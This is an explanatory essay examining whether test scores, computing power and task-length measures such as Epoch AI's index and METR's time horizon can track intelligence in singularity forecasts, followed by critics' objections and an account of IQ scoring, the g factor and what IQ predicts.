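# Whether IQ-style and computational measures capture intelligence in singularity forecasts

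## What do singularity forecasts say will grow, and how is it measured?

An intelligence explosion, often called the singularity, is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to build a more capable successor. Forecasters have argued since the 1960s about whether it will happen, when, and how fast. To estimate its speed, they need a quantity they can track over time, but intelligence has no agreed unit. They therefore plot measures that they hope will track intelligence, such as test scores, the amount of computing power in use, and the length of the jobs that machines can finish. Critics object that these measures leave out intuition, creativity and common sense, and that they can rise without a rise in intelligence.

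### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

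Good did not explain why the machine should be able to improve on itself. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that if people built the machine, it is within the range of what people can design, and a better designer than any person can go beyond that range. The machine's successor is then an even better designer, so the same reasoning applies again.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine has no unit of measurement. It requires only that the machine far surpass people in each intellectual activity. The paper's numbers measure other things. Good noted that the human cerebral cortex has roughly five billion neurons and that computers might pulse a million times faster, and concluded that the machine would probably have to do a great many things in parallel. He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes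 had been worth to the world. The closest he came to giving a growth rate was a guess that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

He also mentioned the abilities that critics would later call missing. He wrote that machines were faster and more accurate than people but less imaginative. He added that much of what requires imagination from an amateur chess player is routine for a master, so a machine might look imaginative to many observers.

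### Three meanings of "singularity"

Good did not call this a "singularity". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the word into the discussion in the 1980s with a different emphasis. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described the singularity as the point at which people must discard their models of the future, because greater-than-human intelligence will be driving events. He expected it between 2005 and 2030, largely because of trends in computer hardware.

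The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word and changed its meaning again. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The growth it describes is extremely steep but finite. Kurzweil expresses the change in years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and expects the twenty-first century to contain about 20,000 of them.

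These are separate claims, and their strong forms conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gave the example of someone who makes a prediction for 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong form of Vinge's idea, which rules out prediction past that arrival. It also contradicts Good's idea, because machines that improve machines would have pushed progress far above the old trend by then.

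Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a point where some quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter similarly reserves "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. Chalmers takes Good's self-repeating process as the core sense of "singularity", and the word has that meaning from here on, except in discussions of a quantity reaching infinity.

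### Faster machines and cleverer machines

A machine could outdo people by thinking faster or better, and forecasts often don't distinguish between the two. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described runaway growth in speed alone. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems as capable as those engineers then take over the work, running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Physical limits would stop the process well before that.

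This loop doesn't make any researcher smarter. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the interesting case. He suggested that a dog's mind, run very fast, might not reach any human insight even after a thousand years of experience. Hutter asks whether a program is really more intelligent than another that always gives the same answers more slowly. If a mind and its environment speed up together, the mind cannot detect the change.

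Hutter concedes that speed and intelligence are harder to separate in practice. Many programs find better answers when they have more time to search, and an agent that thinks faster than its surroundings change can reflect for longer before it acts. Extra speed can therefore improve decisions, up to a limit that depends on the program and on how much information it has.

Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, then combines them. In his example, every two years of the machines' own working time produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could continue without end, infinitely many generations would fit into four ordinary years. We can test whether a machine is twice as fast by timing it, but it is much harder to say how we would test whether it is 10% more intelligent. Forecasters have used three kinds of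 measure as substitutes for an answer to that question.

### Test scores, computation and tasks

Tests are the most familiar measures. An IQ score places one person's performance on mental tests relative to other people's. AI systems are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because each benchmark covers a limited range of tasks, researchers combine them. The research organisation Epoch AI likens its Capabilities Index to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture a broad ability useful across many tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which uses overlapping results to estimate each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time.

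In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the leading systems were improving by an average of about 0.6 units a year on the method's original scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extended that trend to make a forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also proposes watching the trend for a sudden acceleration, which might be an early sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

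Computation is the older measure. Forecasters count the operations per second that computers can perform and compare the total with an estimate for the human brain. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, dates the singularity to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs "a billion times more powerful" as a ratio of computing capacity, with a separate argument from Kurzweil that the necessary software will arrive in time.

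Later forecasters often prefer effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. According to the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), some recent models assume AI that does research as well as a person, then estimate how much of that labour a given stock of computers can supply as the software grows more efficient. This avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. But Ord observes that such models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the supply of labour, and the AI need never become more intelligent than it was at the start.

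The third family of measures is based on work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The tasks are routine professional jobs on a computer. Ord describes the horizon's recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster.

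A simple forecast extends that growth. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 160 hours takes a little over three doublings, so a forecaster who trusts the trend and knows the doubling time can estimate when AI will be able to do month-long tasks. But METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and METR warns against using the current set to estimate longer horizons, so the set can't measure a month-long one.

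### Rankings and units

All of these measures raise the question of construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the attribute that its users say it measures and supports the inferences they draw from its scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from football. A stopwatch measures running speed almost perfectly, and faster runners tend, other things being equal, to be better footballers. But sprint times are a poor test of footballing ability, because they don't measure vision or ball control, and a great player does not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional.

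A second difficulty is how to interpret the numbers, even when the test is fair. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better. They only rank the pupils, so they are an ordinal measure of mathematical ability. On a cardinal scale, the size of differences or ratios is also meaningful. Differences in degrees Celsius are meaningful, since going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same increase as going from 2 to 3. But 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1, because Celsius sets its zero by convention. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful too.

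Epoch AI's index has no such zero. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI chose new reference points for the scale. Epoch AI therefore calls the absolute values meaningless, but says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The Forum essay disputes this, arguing that the equal spacing comes from a curve that the statisticians assume when they convert benchmark results into capability. Other curves can fit the results just as well and would space the systems differently.

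Forecasting an intelligence explosion requires more than a ranking of machines. A ranking can express the claim that each machine is better than the one that designed it, but that could be true forever without an explosion. If the first machine scores 1 and its successors score 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, with each gain half the size of the last, every machine scores higher than the one before and none ever reaches 2. We need to know the sizes of the steps to distinguish this series from an explosion, and "ten times as intelligent" also requires a unit and a true zero.

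The choice of scale can make growth look explosive. Hutter imagines chess programs with a score, I, that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. Programs that score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 are approaching a limit. If the score is restated as 1/(1 − I), the programs play the same chess and stay in the same order, but they now score 10, 100 and 1,000, with no upper limit. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, but the ranking alone gives no reason to prefer it.

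Real measurements of progress can also look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of the underlying measure of strength. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a ten-point gain would mean a fourfold horizon and a twenty-point gain a sixteenfold one, so linear growth in the index would correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

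Some claims remain true when the scale changes. Ord shows that if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. This result applies only to singularities in the mathematical sense, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity.

Better units would not make a measure cover an ability it omits, however. Ord points out that a system could reach an infinite time horizon on METR's kind of task, meaning perfect reliability at jobs of any length, and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. How much this matters depends on the forecast. A forecast about computer jobs might still hold without those abilities, but a forecast that machines will surpass people at everything could not. Good's argument depends on whatever abilities are needed to design better machines.

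## What do critics say these measures leave out?

Critics of singularity forecasts have named dozens of qualities that a test score or a count of operations per second doesn't measure, from common sense to a sense of humour. They often treat three claims about such a quality as one: that the measure omits it, that machines cannot have it, and that there can be no intelligence explosion without it. Each claim needs its own argument. A written driving test doesn't measure eyesight, yet most people who pass it can see, so omitting a quality from a test doesn't show that the test-takers lack it. Even a quality that machines do lack may not be needed for an intelligence explosion, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

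An omission still makes a forecast less reliable. If designing better machines takes judgement and the forecaster's index doesn't measure it, the index can rise for years without an intelligence explosion getting any closer. But to show that no explosion will happen, a critic has to argue that machines need judgement to design better machines and can't acquire it.

Some critics object only to how intelligence is measured, which leaves open what machines can do. According to Chalmers's 2012 reply to commentators on his singularity paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that any measure of intelligence people devise would be so human-centred that it would distort what they wanted to measure. Chalmers answers that a human-centred measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote on his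 blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that without a way to measure intelligence, nobody could tell a human-level machine from one that is somewhat or vastly more intelligent.

### Braga and Logan's list

The fullest list of missing qualities comes from the communication scholar Adriana Braga and the physicist Robert Logan. *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (Braga and Logan, 2017) counts curiosity, imagination, intuition, emotion, passion, desire, pleasure, joy and a sense of beauty as parts of human intelligence. It also includes purpose, goals, values, morality, experience, judgement, wisdom and humour. Braga and Logan borrow the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's distinction between a figure and the ground that gives it meaning. They accuse believers in the singularity of ignoring the ground, which is made up of these qualities, while the figure is logic and calculation, which machines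 already do better than people.

The essay led a special issue of the journal *Information*, for which the pair invited articles on both sides. Logan and Braga (2020) reprint the collection in *AI and the Singularity*, including computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's article *The Singularity May Be Near*.

Braga and Logan argue that everything on the list depends on having a self. They follow Terrence Deacon, a scholar of the evolution of mind, who defines information as being about something, for something and towards some end. A living thing acts in its own interest, if only to find food and stay alive, so it has ends and some things matter to it. Emotion, curiosity and values grow out of that. A computer has no self, they argue, so the signals it handles mean nothing to it. Their example is IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* without knowing what its answers meant or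 that it had won.

This may be a good account of how living things acquired these qualities, but it doesn't show that they can't arise another way. The evidence on emotion has a similar limit. Braga and Logan cite a patient who lost all emotion after damage to part of the prefrontal cortex and could no longer make decisions, though he kept his knowledge and intelligence. Human decisions therefore seem to depend on emotion, but a chess program picks its moves without any, so not every kind of decision requires it.

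Braga and Logan first say that computers cannot be curious, but then say that programmers would have to put the curiosity in, as they say NASA did with its Mars rover Curiosity. They conclude that a machine's curiosity could never exceed a person's. They say the same of its decisions, since its values would come from people. Yet they also describe a program that played Go against itself for three days and then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the human champion. People had supplied the rules and the aim of winning, and the program achieved that aim better than any of them could. Braga and Logan reply that Go is a closed system with fixed rules, whereas science and life are open. That distinction is reasonable, but by relying on it they give up the general principle that a machine can't exceed the people who made it.

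Braga and Logan say that they arrived at their list subjectively, and they accept a reviewer's suggestion that they may be defining a *humane* form of intelligence. They worry that enthusiasts will persuade the public to lower its standard for intelligence until machines can meet it. A forecaster could agree with all of this and accept their definition of intelligence without changing the forecast.

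Two other remarks weaken these critics' case. They say that human and machine intelligence are as different as apples and oranges, so nobody can call one greater than the other. If so, it makes no more sense to say that machines will never surpass people than to say that they will. They also allow that a singularity that doesn't try to duplicate human intelligence is "altogether possible", though it is not their subject. So they offer no real argument that an intelligence explosion would need joy or humour, though they do offer one for imagination and curiosity, which they consider essential to science.

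### Do computers only follow logic?

A machine that designs better machines will presumably need new ideas, and Braga and Logan argue that logic can't supply them. They say logic only shows that one set of statements is equivalent to another, so it can draw out the consequences of an assumption but can't produce a new one. They conclude that a computer, being bound by logic, will never make a scientific breakthrough, because breakthroughs begin with new assumptions.

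Braga and Logan's historical example is the number zero. The Greek philosopher Parmenides reasoned that non-being cannot exist, and they suggest that this is why the Greeks, despite their geometry, never came up with zero. Indian mathematicians, who were more practical and less strict about logic, needed a way to record an empty column on the abacus. They used a mark they called *sunya*, "leave a space", and wrote 302 as 3, sunya, 2. Place-value notation, negative numbers and algebra followed.

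The story illustrates that deduction doesn't determine its own starting points. It can still produce surprises, because mathematicians may take centuries to find a theorem that is implicit in its axioms. But the argument also depends on the premise that computers can only deduce, which describes early AI better than the AI in use today.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in 1965, when it consisted largely of formal rules for a computer to follow. He distinguished knowing *that* something is so, which people can write down in symbols, from knowing *how* to do something, such as recognising a face (Braga and Logan's example). Dreyfus held that such skills depend on context and unconscious instinct, and that programmers would never capture them in formal rules. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who are even more pessimistic about AI than Dreyfus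 was, think he was right about the AI of his day. They summarise his point in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) as the observation that logical statements are only the end product of a tiny part of our mental activity.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train one to recognise faces, engineers feed it labelled photographs and measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. If the training works, the network can identify people in photographs that were not in the training set. Its designers don't give it rules about facial features, and they usually can't state the rule it uses.

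Computers have therefore learned at least one piece of know-how from examples. This doesn't refute what Dreyfus said about hand-written rules, but applying his conclusion to neural networks requires a further argument.

"Computers only follow logic" could mean that each step a computer takes obeys a fixed rule. This is true of networks, whose arithmetic runs on circuits that combine ones and zeros. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, an ordinary computer can carry out every step. It may be true of brains as well, if brain cells obey the laws of physics. The phrase could also mean that a computer reaches its answers by deducing them from stated premises, which is false of networks. Braga and Logan's argument about new assumptions requires this second meaning. Yet they quote with approval the engineer Bart Kosko's remark that machines "approximate functions" and that much of their thinking is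 "hill climbing", which describes the training of a network quite well and does not involve deduction.

Artificial evolution, which Chalmers mentions, also avoids deduction. A program varies its candidate solutions and keeps the ones that do best. Such methods remove one argument that machines can't come up with *good* new assumptions, but they don't prove that machines can. That would take tests of what the machines produce.

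Braga and Logan's later editorial describes a case in which a person did better than software. A gravitational-wave detector at Hanford, in the United States, picked up the merger of two neutron stars, an event no one had observed before. A second detector, at Livingston, also picked it up, but the automated software discarded that signal because of a glitch. A scientist named Reed Essick found it by going through the Livingston data. The editors conclude that AI by itself will never entirely replace human intelligence. The software certainly lacked Essick's willingness to doubt its output, but one program's failure is weak evidence for a claim about all future AI.

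### Understanding, bodies and culture

Chalmers's paper drew 26 published responses, and he classes seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. Three of the seven sceptics say that intelligence is more than information processing. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield fears that AI will leave out understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen fears that it will leave out embodiment (the body's part in thought), and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn fears that it will leave out culture.

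Chalmers replies that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing, and that readers may equate it with understanding if they prefer. He argues that if engineers can copy the workings of the brain, or run a process similar to the evolution that produced it, they can build a machine that understands as much as a person does. If they can then improve their method, they can build one that understands more, and that machine should be able to build a successor that understands even more.

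The last step is the doubtful one, because a machine could understand poetry better than anyone alive and still be no better than its makers at building machines. The substitution works only if "understanding" includes understanding how to build minds.

Pigliucci had already objected to a similar move. When he and others raised the problem of measurement after a talk, Chalmers answered that his argument depended on a quantity "G", which he linked to a set of cognitive capacities, and not on human intelligence or computing power. Pigliucci complained in Rationally Speaking that Chalmers had not specified G, the capacities, or the mathematical function that was supposed to connect them. This seems a harsh criticism of Chalmers's logic, since an argument can hold for any quantity that meets its conditions. It is a stronger criticism of forecasts that give dates, because a trend in computing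 power doesn't show when a machine's understanding will start to grow.

Critics also worry that a machine might behave just as if it understood without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this worry aside in his 2010 paper by stipulating that, for the purposes of his argument, only behaviour counts towards intelligence. Under that stipulation, one item on Braga and Logan's list, Watson's failure to enjoy its victory, is irrelevant because enjoyment would not have changed its answers. An inability to form new hypotheses would still count, since it would affect what the machine produced.

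Chalmers says that designers can build in bodies and culture. They could put the AI in a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its body and surroundings. He concedes that the second option might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. His rough estimate is that scientists will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows a second century for the other features of the brain that matter to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its environment.

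Those dates are consistent with Chalmers's forecast, since he claims only that human-level AI will arrive within centuries. A forecaster who expects a singularity in 2045 cannot give the same answer without a faster way to supply what is missing. There may be a faster way to supply culture, since companies already train language models on enormous quantities of human writing.

Unlike most of these critics, Heylighen also offers a reason why a missing quality would slow an intelligence explosion. He suggests that a lack of values might act like a shortage of resources, making each improvement smaller than the last until progress levels off. According to Chalmers, Heylighen's only reason for expecting this lack of values is that values require a rich environment. Chalmers again answers that designers could give the machine one.

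### Many kinds of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that there is a single quantity to measure. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he considers how one would rank squirrels, octopuses, parrots and gorillas by intelligence. Zoologists have no evidence for such a ranking, because animals are good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects a "Cambrian explosion" of new kinds of mind, like the period when many groups of animals first appeared, rather than something like a nuclear explosion.

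Kelly's view shows that someone can accept some of the three claims without accepting all of them. He agrees that any single score leaves out most of intelligence. He also thinks that a silicon machine will never think exactly like a person, because the material affects which kinds of thinking run well in real time. But he considers this difference AI's main asset, since people will want machines that can think in ways humans can't.

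Believers in superintelligence can accept much of this criticism. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a debate with Dennett published by Edge, Chalmers remarks that the hundred billion or so human minds that have existed fill only the tiniest corner of the space of possible minds. A space that large could contain both minds that are merely different from ours and minds that are better at everything.

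If intelligence has many dimensions, nobody can rank all minds in a single order. A machine might still beat people on every dimension at once, which is how Good defined his ultraintelligent machine. Kelly replies that engineers always face trade-offs. He notes that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task. A machine built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. This seems right as a comparison between machines, but human brains involve trade-offs too, and a general machine could lose to every specialised machine and still outperform people.

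An explosion may not even require that much, since Good's argument depends on one activity, designing machines. Kelly's list of minds that might one day exist includes a mind that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a still greater one, so he doesn't rule out the process Good described.

Kelly's better arguments are about speed. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He says thought alone won't reveal how cells age, because that takes experiments, and experiments on living things take time. He also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of the algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly wrote that there was no evidence of exponential growth in intelligence on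 any measure. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, but it covers routine computer work, only a small part of what Kelly means by intelligence.

### Minds that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith have the most ambitious argument. They hold that engineers will never build a machine with even the general cognitive abilities of a crow, and that the obstacle is mathematical. In outline, they reason as follows:

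1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts what it will do.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Some critics argue from the nature of complex systems that human-level AI is impossible, and they compare the hope for it to the hope for a perpetual motion machine. A complex system, in their sense, is more than a complicated one. Describing it by its averages loses information, and its next state depends on a long history rather than on the last step or two. Turbulent flow in a liquid is among their simplest examples.

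In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, disputes both the emulation premise and the claim that complex systems defy modelling. He first examines Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible", which they say means mathematically impossible, as in the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved by contradiction that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof for complex systems. They survey existing methods, find none adequate, and cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no breakthrough will come. Rapaport objects that this shows only that nobody knows how to model such systems now. He adds that the textbook they rely on for the theory of complex systems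 rejects the idea that these systems are incomprehensible, and calls them algorithmic.

He also doubts that a machine would need a model precise enough to predict one particular brain. People get by in a complex world with partial and often mistaken ideas of how it works. They drive cars imperfectly, misjudge emergencies and miss puns. Human ability varies widely, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

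Landgrebe and Smith object that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail, because its results depart from reality exponentially fast. This divergence would prevent a model from predicting what one person will do, but it is much less clear that it would stop a machine from thinking. In weather forecasting, small errors grow too quickly for any simulation to predict the weather on a given day next year, but the simulated atmosphere still has storms. In the same way, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the brain that scientists copied and still be able to think.

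Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. In his view, engineers can try other means and needn't copy the brain. Language provides a test, because Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. By mid-2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond in that way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. He was defending the possibility of human-level AI, and says he is not arguing for the singularity.

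Landgrebe and Smith argue explicitly that an intelligence explosion would need the abilities these measures leave out. They say an AI system that set out to build a more intelligent one would depend on people's help, at least in the early stages. To get that help, it would have to communicate persuasively with them about a series of highly complex goals, and they think only a machine with general, human-level intelligence could do so. The argument is weakest in assuming that people would need persuading. Staff at a company that already uses AI systems for AI research want better systems anyway. The systems would still have to be good at the research, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that this requires the rest of human intelligence.

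## What does an IQ score capture in people, and what does it leave out?

Whether doing research requires all of human intelligence is partly a question about people, and psychologists have more than a century of evidence on it. They know how closely different mental abilities correlate, what a single score can predict, and roughly how much of creativity, judgement and intuition it misses. Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing people with one another, and the IQ scale is also based on such comparisons.

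### From right answers to a score

People taking an IQ test define words, repeat strings of digits backwards, copy patterns with blocks and work out the rule behind a series of shapes. The number of right answers, called the raw score, means little by itself, so a psychologist compares it with the norm, the scores of a large sample of people of the same age. This gives a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) by which the person's score is above or below average. The IQ is 100 + 15*z*.

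Suppose ten-year-olds average 36 right answers, with a standard deviation of 6. A ten-year-old with 42 right answers is one standard deviation above average, so her *z*-score is 1 and her IQ is 115, higher than about 84% of children her age. A fourteen-year-old with the same 42 right answers might get an IQ below 100, because other fourteen-year-olds get more right. Test publishers also usually adjust the conversion so that IQs follow a bell curve, which means that an IQ in effect gives a person's rank among people of the same age.

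About one person in 30,000 has an IQ of 160 or higher, which is four standard deviations above average. For an IQ of 195, it is about one in 8 billion, or one person in the whole world. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, and on a bell curve the chance of that is one in a number 784 digits long. No population is large enough to contain such a person, so the score has no meaning on this scale. Test publishers lack data even for much lower scores, since a sample of a few thousand people will probably include nobody with an IQ of 160 or higher.

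Like the Celsius scale, IQ has no true zero, so someone with an IQ of 160 is not 60% more intelligent than average. IQ also can't show progress across a whole population. If everyone started getting more answers right, test publishers would collect new norms and reset the average to 100.

### The g factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests look unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 sets of test results from the twentieth century and found positive correlations in all of them, including results from researchers who had said there was no general factor.

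Psychologists summarise these correlations using factor analysis. In its simplest form, the method assumes that each test reflects one factor common to all the tests, plus something specific to that test. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the common factor, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and shape puzzles 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.56. The analyst looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations. The resulting common factor is called the g factor.

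Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores that g accounts for. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 give 64%, 49% and 16%, an average of 43%, which is close to the roughly 40% Carroll found in a typical varied set of tests. The other 60% comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from skills that only one test requires, and from luck on the day. An IQ score adds up results from varied tests, so much of this other variation averages out and the total is a good estimate of g. But two people with the same IQ can have very different strengths.

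### What the scores predict

The evidence is strongest for schooling. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between intelligence scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.8 means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen pupils will also do better in the examinations about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A 15-point advantage in youth is also associated with a 20–25% lower risk of many illnesses, and of death, over the following decades.

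Psychologists used to think that IQ predicted performance at work almost as well. For more than twenty years, the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that most hiring methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed, and they estimated a correlation of 0.31 for cognitive ability. By the same calculation as for the pupils, a correlation of 0.31 means that the higher scorer of two workers is the better worker about 60% of the time, compared with 67% for a correlation of 0.51.

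The dispute is about a statistical adjustment. If an employer hires only high scorers, the staff's scores are much alike, and the correlation between their scores and job performance understates how well the test would have predicted performance among all the applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. But Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that about 80% of the studies tested people who were already in their jobs and had almost never been hired using that test. Their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would, yet earlier reviewers had applied the large adjustment to these studies too. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the adjustment and rejects the lower figure.

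In 113 studies from this century, Griebe and colleagues found an even lower correlation of 0.23 after adjustment. They suggest that the older studies mostly covered manufacturing jobs, where performance meant the quantity and quality of output, while employers now also value teamwork and helpfulness. Sackett and colleagues still consider cognitive ability the best predictor available for jobs that begin with long and expensive training. So the tests seem better at showing who will learn quickly than who will be good at the job in every respect.

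These figures cover the whole range of ability, while the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, covers the top. Ordinary school tests can't separate very able children, who all get nearly everything right, so the researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance test for people about four years older. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, whom the researchers divided into quarters by score. Over 25 years later, the top quarter were more likely than the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a scientific publication, a patent or a very high income.

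Among 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% later earned doctorates and 15% held patents, compared with under 2% and about 1% of the general population. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that more ability matters at every level. Still, most of these participants had no patent. Opportunity matters too, and a feature in Nature (2016) reported criticism that talent searches overlook able children, especially in poor and rural districts.

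A single total score would also have hidden much of what the study found. Children who were stronger in mathematics than in language tended to go into science and engineering, and those with the opposite pattern into writing, law or the humanities. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* notes that this tilt is unrelated to g, yet predicts which field people succeed in. Among 160 participants who had published or patented something by the age of 48, mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5% of the variation in the kind of work they produced. Adding a test of spatial ability, which the SAT doesn't measure, raised that to 18%.

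### What is g?

Psychologists agree that scores on different mental tests are correlated, but disagree about the cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two possibilities. General intelligence could cause the scores, as temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, or it could just summarise them, as an economic index summarises how companies are doing without affecting them.

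On the thermometer view, g is a real property of the brain. Candidates include mental processing speed, working memory capacity (how much information a person can keep in mind while using it) and the efficiency of nerve cells. All of these have some relation to test scores, but none is generally accepted as the single cause. Deary and colleagues, who are sympathetic to g, say its meaning is still unknown.

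The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that factor analysis provides no evidence for such a cause. Whenever measurements all correlate positively, factor analysis will find a general factor, whatever produced the correlations. Shalizi simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and made up 11 tests, each of which drew on several hundred of those abilities, with a good deal of overlap. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variation in the scores, and for 29% on average when he repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The simulation contained no general ability, so the scores correlated only because of the overlap between tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson had proposed this explanation in the 1910s.

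Defenders of g reply that factor analysis doesn't make the tests correlate. The correlation is an empirical discovery, and it could have turned out otherwise. Shalizi answers that psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones. This is partly right, but it hardly explains why tests as different as vocabulary and block patterns correlated before there was a standard to copy. Deary and colleagues also point out that two quite different sets of tests produce nearly the same g, but Thomson's model also predicts this, since two long sets of tests would draw on many of the same abilities.

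Thomson's model has its own problems. If tests correlate because they share ingredients, scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards should correlate very strongly, but they correlate only modestly. Shalizi acknowledges that a single factor fits his simulated scores too well, whereas real IQ tests need several.

van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), offer a third explanation, which they call mutualism. A better vocabulary helps a child to reason, and better reasoning helps her to learn new words. In their model, each ability grows towards its own limit, and its growth also helps the others. They compare the mind to a lake, where clean water, plants and fish all support one another. Good lakes will then be better than bad ones on every measure, though no single quality of "lakeness" makes them so.

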